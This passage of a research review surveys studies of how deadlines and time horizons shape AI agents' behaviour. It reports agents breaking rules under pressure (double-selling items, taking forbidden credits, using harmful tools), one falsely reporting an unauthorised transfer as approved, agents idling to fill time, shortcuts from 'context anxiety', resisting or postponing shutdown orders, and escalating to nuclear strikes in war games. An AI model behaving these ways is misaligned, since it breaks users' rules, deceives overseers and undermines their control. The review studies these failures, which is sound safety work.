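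The countdown had a statistically clear benefit in only five of the ten model configurations tested. Some of the others, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never reached a deal with or without it, so they provide little evidence about timekeeping. The experiment also had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would do better than the models when told the limit only once.

### Noticing that information is out of date

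Time also passes between messages. If a user asks for a share price before lunch and again afterwards, the agent should look it up again, but it doesn't need to recheck the radius of the Earth. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote 76 such scenarios and produced 1,864 conversations from them. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the final question. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again with a tool or answer from what it already had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the judges clearly agreed.

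Each model's score was the average of how often it checked when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when they didn't. A model that always checks gets 100% and 0%, for a score of 50%, the same as random guessing. The best of 18 models scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none reached 65% when every message had one.

Timestamps mostly made the models check more often, whether or not people thought a check was necessary. The models also checked more often in longer conversations, which suggests they used the number of messages as a rough substitute for elapsed time. The Qwen3 models rarely used the timestamps, which appeared in their written reasoning less than 4% of the time.

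A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped advanced reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini, but did little for most others. Training on human preferences produced large gains in models with up to 8 billion parameters, even in scenarios not seen in training. It therefore seems that developers can train away this kind of temporal blindness, at least in small models and for a narrow task.

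### Working for a set time

Newer agents can check a clock at any time, but they differ greatly in how well they use it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (*AgentTime*, 2026) collected 222 tasks in areas such as coding, computer use and automated research. They asked each agent to work on every task for three different lengths of time, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. The requested times ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. They told the agent to work for the full period but did not force it to stop at the end.

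| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical error | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |

(An agent that works for 30 minutes or two hours when asked for one hour has an error of 2 times.)

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest time requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The requested time affected it much more on open-ended work, where there was always something left to improve. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also ran Fable in OpenAI's agent software and Astra in Anthropic's. Most of the gap between the two models remained, so it comes mainly from the models rather than the software.

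An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs whose transcripts the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish the task and then ran a command that made the computer wait until the time was up. In another 74, it went back over earlier work, which may or may not have been useful. Even the longest requested times improved the score on only about a quarter of tasks.

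Astra and Sol were worse at predicting how long a task would take them than at working for a requested time. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, Fable's by 2.6 and Sol's by 3.8, and most of the forecasts were too high. Astra can therefore keep to a time limit without knowing how long the task will take.

Estimating the time already spent was easier, as long as the transcript contained clues. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's error rose to a factor of 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from short question-answering runs. The agents' ability to track time thus depends heavily on what their operators let them see, although some agents may look for the information themselves. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a public investigation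 by Von Arx and colleagues, which reports that agents apparently from internal OpenAI runs used an external "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end.

Each agent ran each task only once per requested time, and the researchers used a single wording. Asking an agent to fill an hour also differs from telling it to finish within an hour. Still, the overruns show that an instruction about time can't replace an enforced limit. An operator can stop an agent at 5 p.m. whether or not it tracks the time, but the deadline can affect its earlier actions only if the agent registers it. If an agent told to finish by 5 p.m. keeps ordering stock at 4:55, its objective may include next week's sales, or it may have lost track of the time. An experimenter has to rule out the second explanation before treating the orders as evidence of a long objective horizon.

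## Rule-breaking and reluctance to stop when time runs short

Suppose the warehouse agent has to ship a batch of medicines by Friday, and company rules require a safety inspection that takes three days. If the batch arrives on Monday, the agent can follow the rules and still ship on time. If it arrives on Thursday, the agent has to miss the deadline, ask for more time or skip the inspection. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) argues that a shortage of time can push an agent towards breaking a rule even if nobody asks it to. A deadline might also change an agent's behaviour just by making the task sound urgent. Researchers have tested agents with deadlines, sales targets, shrinking budgets and orders to stop, but many of the experiments change several of these at once.

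### Deadlines and sales targets in a marketplace

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace where language-model agents buy and sell for users. They ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, then made copies of each market and ran every copy for another seven days. In each copy, one of five tested models took over the same 20 agents.

Under the ordinary instructions, these agents had buying and selling goals and some rules, such as listing only items they owned. In the pressured version, the researchers told them to make at least three sales within five days and at least two purchases within three days. They also set a payment deadline and a price limit for each purchase. The platform let sellers accept several offers for the same item, so each agent had to keep track of what it had already promised.

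| | Ordinary instructions | Targets and deadlines added |
|---|---|---|
| Deals agreed | 1,457 | 1,921 |
| Attempts to promise one item to several buyers | 71 | 107 |
| Double promises carried through | 58 | 95 |
| Agents that met both targets | 7% | 12% |

All five models made more double promises under pressure, although nothing in the instructions told them to break rules. Part of the increase comes from the larger number of deals. If double promises had grown in proportion to deals, there would have been about 94 attempts, so the extra deals could account for 23 of the 36 additional attempts. They might account for more, because a seller who keeps accepting offers on a limited stock is increasingly likely to accept two for the same item.

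Some double promises may also result from losing track of stock. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 tried to promise an item twice in 16 cases, but its recorded reasoning showed it considering this in only 6.

The experiment can't show how much of the change came from the deadline, because the researchers introduced the deadline, the sales targets and the price limit at the same time. An agent told to make three sales with no time limit might accept just as many offers. To isolate the deadline, researchers could keep the target at three sales and give different agents two, five or seven days to reach it. If time pressure matters, double promises should be more common among agents given less time.

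A target alone can lead an agent to break rules. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economic tasks. They broke rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases, depending on the model, even when neither the user nor any other character asked them to. In one comparison, every model refused a direct request to exceed a limit, but several exceeded it unprompted when they had a target for returns.

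### Blocking the honest route

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents seven office tasks in simulated computer workspaces and changed one condition at a time. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent can scale down the team's services and request an extension, or use a tool to take credits from another team, which the rules forbid without the finance department's approval.

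The researchers ran ten models three times on eight versions of each task, producing 1,680 samples. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The 86 cases include 18 from two versions whose rules allowed the shortcut.

| Version of the tasks | Shortcuts in 210 samples |
|---|---|
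| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but success is described as critical | 4 |
| Rule against the shortcut is vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed, but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of shortcuts from 1.9% to 17.6%. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. The agents also rarely used a shortcut that didn't help with the task, even when the rules allowed it, which suggests that they took shortcuts mainly to get the work done. A review of the transcripts supports this, confirming 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts taken for the sake of the task. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official procedure first.

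Several of the tasks contain deadlines. One agent has to submit a computing job in time, another has to save a model's training progress before a cost-control system ends the run, and a third has to submit an analysis before its machine shuts down. But the eight versions don't vary these deadlines, so the experiment doesn't measure their effect.

The results suggest that a deadline would be most dangerous when it is too short for the official procedure. If finance takes two hours to approve a transfer, for example, an agent can follow the procedure under a three-hour deadline but not under a one-hour deadline. The agent might therefore behave well under any deadline that leaves time for the approval, however urgent the request sounds, and much worse under a slightly shorter one. Researchers could test this by varying the deadline on either side of two hours.

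An agent that can't finish a task without breaking the rules can report that instead. When the official procedure left the team 500 credits short, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task incomplete. GLM-5.1 took the credits from the other team and said that finance could reconcile the accounts later. In another run, Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance, so a user who read only its final report would not have known that the agent had broken a rule.

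Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then looked for ways to discourage the shortcuts. They repeated the blocked version of three tasks with the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder to report obstacles, a specific rule in the prompt, and a tool for reporting that the official procedure was blocked each reduced this to 4 of 18. With the reporting tool, 14 of the 18 runs ended in an accepted report. The samples are small, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved much more than Gemini 3 Flash. Still, a developer who sets a tight deadline could easily give the agent an approved way to report that it can't meet it.

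### Increasingly urgent messages

Critical stakes had no effect in those office tasks, but Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (*PropensityBench*, 2025) found much more rule-breaking when they sent agents a long series of urgent messages. They gave each agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. They told the agent not to use the harmful tool and explained the damage it would do. In a cybersecurity scenario, for example, the harmful tool obtained logs by forcing an increase in access rights.

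The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent that followed the rules could never finish the task. The agent had up to 12 turns before the first of 12 increasingly urgent messages, and up to 12 more after each message. Time was one of six kinds of pressure. Deadlines in the time messages ranged from more than six months away in the mildest to less than an hour away in the most severe. These messages also claimed growing losses from delay and demanded more frequent progress checks, and the later ones came from more senior staff.

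Sehwag and colleagues report that all six kinds of pressure they tested, including time pressure, made agents use the harmful tool more often. Averaged over 12 models and all six kinds of pressure, agents used it in 46.9% of scenarios, compared with 18.6% when they received no urgent messages. The models could recognize that this was not allowed, answering "no" more than 99% of the time when the researchers asked whether they were permitted to use the tool.

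The comparison exaggerates the effect of pressure because agents had more chances to use the harmful tool in the longer runs. Without urgent messages, GPT-4o had only one round of turns and used the tool in 4.7% of scenarios. If it had the same chance of using the tool in each of 13 rounds, it would do so in 1 − 0.953¹³ = 46.5% of scenarios. Sehwag and colleagues found a rate of 46.1%, so the messages may have affected GPT-4o only by prompting it to try again.

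Having more chances to use the harmful tool can't explain every result. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at a rate of 3.7%, which would grow to at most 39% over 13 rounds if the chance per round stayed constant, but its rate reached 77.8%. The model became more likely to use the harmful tool as the run went on, possibly because of the urgent messages or the repeated failure of the safe tool. A run with 12 neutral messages would help separate these two causes.

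A near deadline also can't explain failures that happened early. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest failure rate, at 79%, and its failures came on average at about the first of the 12 pressure levels. Giving the harmful tools harmless-sounding names while keeping the warnings also raised the share of scenarios in which OpenAI's o4-mini used them from 15.8% to 59.3%.

Agents may also follow rules less reliably because a run is long. In a preliminary test, Jiang and Tang had agents plan trips over more than 50 steps, compared with the usual 10 to 20, and gave them no corrections along the way. The agents broke more rules, especially explicit requirements such as the user's budget. Jiang and Tang attribute this to pressure that builds up during the task, but the agents could also have lost track of their instructions as the transcript grew. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

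### Orders to stop in the middle of a task

An order to stop leaves an agent no time. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond to one. They cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, added a request to stop, and asked each model to continue from there. The test program logged any further commands from the model but did not carry them out.

The recordings came from three collections, with 50 tasks or sessions from each. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2, they complete various tasks through a command line. SWE-chat contains real developers' conversations with coding agents. Each model received six different stop requests at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests across all models. The requests were a direct order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a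 notice that a production incident needed the agent's computing resources, a notice of a scheduled shutdown, a notice that the task was cancelled, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget and must stop.

A model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check whether the request was genuine. To make this check possible, the researchers signed each request with a secret cryptographic key. The model's instructions contained a fingerprint, a short code that identified the trusted operator's key. If the model asked for a check, a separate program verified the signature and reported the result. The model then had to respond to the request.

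Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed the shutdown, refused it or carried on with the task. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, at 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below about 0.3% in all three settings. The researchers separately counted another 2% to 6% of responses that were empty, garbled or otherwise unclear.

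On SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, most non-compliant models issued the next command for the task without saying that they were refusing. An operator who watched only for explicit refusals would therefore miss most cases of non-compliance.

### Genuine and false requests

An attacker might hide a false stop request in the files and messages a coding agent reads, so a model that ignores such a request may be following its operator's wishes. In 38.6% of non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench, the model described the request as suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check before ignoring the request.

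Biyani and colleagues also ran SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench without the signature check, and non-compliance rose sharply for most models. Their scoring exaggerates the difference because it counted unclear responses as non-compliant only in the runs without the check. The first two columns below instead show how often each model failed to stop for any reason.

| Model on Terminal-Bench 2 | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Stopped for a false request |
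|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when the check was available. DeepSeek did worse, mainly because a fifth of its responses were neither a stop nor clear work on the task. The check may not have caused all of the improvement, because in those runs the researchers also told the model who the trusted operator was and labelled each request as signed. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in nearly all of the Terminal-Bench tests but ran the check in only 7% of them.

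For the last column, the researchers hid a stop request in data that the agent read during its task, such as a spreadsheet or a code file, so that stopping was a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models that complied most often with real requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones, and Qwen stopped for none. When an agent can't verify stop requests, a low rate of shutdown resistance may partly reflect gullibility, and a high rate may partly reflect caution.

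In the clearest cases of resistance, the model checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and still didn't comply. These cases made up 0.2% of all responses on SWE-bench, 0.4% on Terminal-Bench and 0.8% on SWE-chat. Some of them may still be misunderstandings. In about a fifth of non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but used the command for postponing.

### Reluctance to leave work unfinished

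The models' stated reasons suggest that some didn't comply because they had almost completed the task. "Nearly finished" was the reason in 14.4% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 5.4% on Terminal-Bench and 8.0% on SWE-chat. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a completed fix.

If this reluctance were the main cause, models should resist more towards the end of a task. On SWE-bench, non-compliance did rise, from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance fell overall, from 4.0% in the first tenth to 1.9% at the end, although it peaked at 4.5% just after the middle.

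Much of the difference comes from models treating the request as suspicious. On Terminal-Bench, they dismissed it for this reason in 2.8% of all responses in the first tenth of the recording, but in only 0.3% in the last tenth. Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% to 2.9% between the same points, largely because it dismissed fewer requests as suspicious. On SWE-chat, the overall non-compliance rate hardly changed with position. Position here means progress through the recorded conversation, which may not match the time spent or the share of the work completed.

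Discounting can explain why an agent with a short horizon might still resist stopping near the end of a task. Suppose an agent values finishing at 1 and stopping as ordered at 0.2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per step, it prefers to carry on if it has 15 or fewer steps left; with γ = 0.99, the limit is 160 steps. Shortening the agent's horizon therefore removes the incentive to resist early in a long task but leaves it in place for the last few steps. This is only an illustration, but it fits the rise on SWE-bench.

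The stated reasons are weaker evidence than the rates. A separate AI model sorted the responses into categories, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason. A model's explanation may also differ from the cause of its behaviour.

### A budget warning as a reason to hurry

The token budget warning is the closest of the six requests to a deadline, and it led to the most non-compliance on SWE-bench, at 1.5%. One response from Kimi was "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", although the message had told it to stop immediately.

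Models rarely treated the warning as a reason to hurry. They did so in about 7 of the roughly 51 non-compliant responses it produced on SWE-bench. In 12 they said the task was nearly finished, and in 25 they gave no reason. In the runs without a signature check, however, the warning produced more non-compliance than any other request, at 21% on SWE-bench and 31% on Terminal-Bench. Claude Fable 5 failed to stop in 70% of its Terminal-Bench tests with this warning.

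The wording probably contributes to the problem. A message that an agent has used 95% of its budget implies that 5% is left, and an agent inclined to finish can treat that as permission to use the rest. The message about a cancelled task gives no such reason to continue, because it states that nobody will use the agent's changes. With the signature check available, that message produced the least non-compliance in all three settings. An operator who wants an agent to stop immediately may therefore do better to leave the remaining budget out of the order.

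These tests measure only how models respond once an order arrives. An agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the order would score as fully compliant. Biyani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of that behaviour.

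### Deployed agents that wrap up early

An agent that believes its run is about to end may also stop too soon. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long task can fill it. The agent's software then has to summarise or remove earlier material, or end the run.

The software company Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, in September 2025 to use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a behaviour it calls "context anxiety". When the model believed it was nearing the end of its context window, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even though it had plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

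Instructions at the start of the prompt weren't enough to prevent the shortcuts, so the developers repeated the instructions at the end. They also found a simpler solution, which was to switch on a version of the model with a context window of one million tokens but let it use only 200,000. The model then behaved as if it had plenty of space and stopped taking shortcuts.

The developers changed the apparent limit while keeping actual use within 200,000 tokens, so the result suggests that the model's behavior depended more on how much context appeared to remain than on the length of its transcript. Cognition doesn't give the number of runs or the rate of shortcuts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

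The shortcuts Cognition describes are mostly poor work, and Cognition doesn't report the model breaking safety rules. Poor work can still have serious consequences for a user, for example if a coding agent skips its final tests because it expects to run out of space. *Late but Valuable* (2026) cites a study that found similar lapses under time pressure, in which reasoning models cut their reasoning short and gave wrong answers.

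The problem may be less severe in newer models. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (July 2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, calls Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. That is one customer's judgement on the developer's own website, and it doesn't show how the model behaves when it believes its context is about to end. Researchers could test this by telling the same agent, at the same point in a task, that it has 5%, 20% or 80% of its context left, and measuring how many checks it skips.

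## Strategic games with a known or uncertain end

An agent may deal with the same supplier, customer or rival many times, so how it treats them today can affect how they treat it later. That gives it a reason to behave well while it expects more dealings, but the reason may disappear as the last one approaches. Researchers test this with repeated games, in which they can state exactly when play will stop or how likely it is to continue.

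### Why a known last round undermines cooperation

Suppose the warehouse agent buys paper every week from a supplier run by another agent. The supplier can cooperate by sending good paper or defect by sending damp paper, and the warehouse can cooperate by paying in full or defect by holding back part of the bill. Each has to choose before seeing what the other has done.

| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
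|---|---|---|
| Warehouse cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Warehouse defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Points for the warehouse, then for the supplier.)

This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever the supplier does, the warehouse scores more by defecting (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for the supplier. If they trade only once and care only about their own points, both defect and get 1 point each, although both could have had 3. For repeated play, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) adds the condition that players must not do better by taking turns to exploit each other than by always cooperating. Here, taking turns would earn each an average of 2.5 points a week, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating.

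Now suppose they have a contract for exactly ten weeks. In week 10 neither agent has any future trade to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this in week 9, so they have no reason to cooperate then and defect in that week too. The same reasoning applies to week 8 and every earlier week. They never cooperate, and each finishes with 10 points instead of 30. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves the same result for a related game, in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to help another. The proof holds for any discount factor γ, so even patient players defect when both know which round is last.

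The argument depends on strong assumptions, including that each agent expects the other to reason in the same way. Suppose instead that the supplier plays *tit-for-tat*: it cooperates in the first week and then copies what the warehouse did the week before. The warehouse now does best by cooperating for nine weeks and defecting in the tenth, which earns it 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points. Cooperating throughout would earn it 30 points, and defecting throughout would earn it 5 + 9 × 1 = 14.

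### How a chance of another round can sustain cooperation

Suppose the contract has no fixed end, but each week there is a probability δ that the two will trade again the next week. The supplier cooperates until the warehouse defects once, and then defects for ever. If the warehouse always cooperates, its expected total is 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). If it defects now, it gets 5 points this week and 1 point in every later week, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

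3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. In general, the threshold is the gain from one betrayal divided by the gap between the betrayer's payoff and the payoff when both defect, which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1). Against tit-for-tat, which punishes a single defection only once, the threshold rises to 2/3.

With δ = 0.9 the trading lasts ten weeks on average, the same as under the fixed contract, but cooperating is now worth 30 points and defecting only 14. Even then, the theory doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if each agent expects the other to defect every week, neither gains anything by cooperating alone.

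If the warehouse agent also discounts by γ per week, the condition becomes δγ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, it will cooperate only if γ is at least about 0.56, and an agent with γ = 0 will always defect. Shortening an agent's objective horizon can therefore remove its incentive to keep a good reputation.

### Varying the chance that the game ends

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested language models with these payoffs. They told each model the chance that the match would end after any given round, showed it the match history and instructed it to maximise its total score. The models played in tournaments of 24 agents, most of which followed fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. After each of five phases, the more successful strategies could gain copies at the expense of the others.

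| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o-mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

The first two rows correspond to δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.75, both above the threshold of 1/2, and the last to δ = 0.25, which is below it. The theory therefore predicts Gemini's collapse. GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating and had died out by the third phase of that tournament.

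Gemini also became more ruthless when the chance of the game ending rose from 10% to 25%. After betraying a cooperative opponent, it went back to cooperating in only 13% of cases, down from 20%. GPT-4o-mini became more forgiving, though its overall rate of cooperation hardly changed. It returned to cooperating after 56% of its own betrayals, up from 33%, and after 19% of its opponent's betrayals, up from 16%.

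These differences may not all come from the horizon. In the 10% tournament, an unforgiving strategy designed to infer its opponent's type grew from two copies to seven, while in the 25% tournament the population never changed. The models therefore met different opponents in the two settings. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each setting only once, with small models that are now old.

Gemini's written reasoning also gives some evidence that it was responding to the horizon. In one match with a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini calculated that the match would last four rounds on average, when the correct figure is 1.33, and decided to cooperate. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the mistake shows the reasoning was shaping the choice. One case can't establish that, but it was the only one in their sample from this tournament in which Gemini mentioned the horizon and still cooperated.

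### Fixed and random endings of the same average length

A game with a random ending differs from one with a fixed ending, even if both last equally long on average. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (*Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, 2025) compared the two by repeating an experiment that Pedro Dal Bó ran with students in 2005. They gave six models the students' instructions, including the statement that the player was a UCLA undergraduate. Some games had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same average lengths.

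| Average length | People, fixed end | People, random end | Models, fixed end | Models, random end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 rounds | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 rounds | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

(Share of choices that were cooperative.)

In longer games, both people and models cooperated more when the end was random. The payoffs were 100, 65, 35 and 10, so the threshold for δ is 35/65, or about 0.54. δ is just below this threshold in the two-round random game and well above it in the four-round one. People cooperated more in the four-round random game than in the two-round one, but the models didn't.

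The one-round games show the effect of wording most clearly, because a game with no chance of continuing is the same as a game fixed at one round. People treated the two alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the instructions described a random ending. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning a future in the prompt triggers cooperation even when there are no later rounds. Nearly all of the increase comes from two models, though. Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 38% to 100% and Claude 3.7's from 25% to 63%, while the other four averaged about 9% under both wordings. Each model made at most 32 choices in each version, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

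Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a similar insensitivity in Qwen 2.5, a family of small open models. In Teo's game, four players each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing raised the group's total but reduced the contributor's own payoff. The models contributed more when the game had an indefinite end than when it had a known one, but they didn't contribute less in the last round when Teo pointed it out. Teo concludes that the models recall how people usually play a type of game and don't work backwards from its end.

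### Stronger models and the last round

Some newer models clearly react to the last round. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games against each other and against fixed strategies, and told them the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% of the time through round 9, then never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 started at about 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10, compared with 10–20% for people. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

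Only GPT-5 Nano played roughly as backward induction predicts. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern earns 32 points against tit-for-tat, one of its opponents, and would be sensible against anyone likely to return favours. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up points by cooperating in the last round. Affonso thinks the model may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction to such choices.

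A model's behaviour in these games is a poor predictor of its successor's. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50% (GPT-4o mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%. The 2025 tournaments, in which OpenAI's model was friendly and Google's was ruthless, may therefore be of little use for predicting how either company's later models behave.

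### An audit of what the players knew

A game can test backward induction only if the players know when it ends. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found that their own earlier work didn't meet this condition. They had run 15-round prisoner's dilemmas and compared the models' cooperation with the constant defection that backward induction predicts. Their prompts gave the current round number but didn't indicate which round was the last. They withdrew the comparison because a player who thinks the game may well continue can have good reason to cooperate.

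They also found that the first version had recorded missing answers as defections. Kimi K2 often used up its 1,024-token limit on reasoning before answering, and 1,498 of its 1,920 recorded moves were empty. In the original data, cooperation fell to 76% in the later rounds, which looks like a response to the approaching end. Among genuine answers, it stayed at about 90% through round 15.

The prompt therefore has to state the horizon and say that the opponent knows it too. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) tells each player that there is a 70% chance of another round and that its opponent has the same information. Researchers also need to try several wordings. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described a bluffing game in three ways. GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time with the original description and at least 65% of the time with the other two, while Claude Haiku's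 rate stayed at about 59%. To isolate the effect of the horizon, an experimenter could change only the probability in the prompt and ask the model how many rounds it expects, which would catch errors like Gemini's.

### Simulated nuclear crises

The prisoner's dilemma offers only two moves, and its stakes never change. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tests deadlines in a richer game, in which two models lead rival nuclear powers in a crisis. On each turn, both models assess the situation, forecast the rival's move, announce an intention and choose an action, which may differ from what they announced. They choose from 30 options described in words. Each option has a hidden score, such as 125 for a hint at nuclear weapons, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for a threat against major cities and 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack. The side that chooses the more aggressive action generally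 gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game at once.

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, including three in which a model played a copy of itself. Nine games were "open-ended", although the models knew that these games would last at most 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won | Average action, open-ended | Average action, deadline |
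|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

(Games won leave out those that a model played against itself.)

GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% in open-ended games to 75% in games with deadlines, and the median of its most extreme action per game rose from 175 to 900. Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%, although its own conduct hardly changed, with a median peak of about 850 in both kinds of game. Claude lost mainly because GPT-5.2 had become more aggressive. It won all three open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with deadlines.

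A deadline could produce this change in any player that wants to win, just as the simulated car took more risks as its time ran out. A player that is behind on the last turn will lose if it holds back. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way on the last turn of a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, writing that there was "no future turn to recover". It then chose a limited nuclear strike and won.

The games don't isolate the effect of the deadline, however, because the open-ended and deadline games used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power between states. In one deadline scenario, the prompt said that the side striking first would probably survive and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. Another said that defeat would end in the overthrow of the government and that "all options must be considered". These prompts might have provoked nuclear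 strikes even without a deadline. Payne acknowledges this, but considers the change too consistent across scenarios to be explained by their content. The mineral contest supports that view, since it had a deadline but no threat to the country's survival. But GPT-5.2 played only two games in that scenario, with peaks of 450 and 725, lower than in most of its other deadline games.

The sample is also small. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against rivals, the chance that none came in the four open-ended games would be 3%. That is suggestive, but Claude's reversal does not separately confirm it, because three of Claude's four deadline losses were games that GPT-5.2 won.

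Chance also affected events within the games, because an accident rule had a 5–15% probability of raising any nuclear-level action by one to three steps. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through the accident rule, after choosing a campaign of several smaller nuclear strikes (725) in one game and a final warning (950) in the other. Counting the actions it chose instead lowers its median peak under deadlines from 900 to about 790, which is still far above 175. GPT-5.2 won both games, so without the accidents it might have won as few as four of its eight games.

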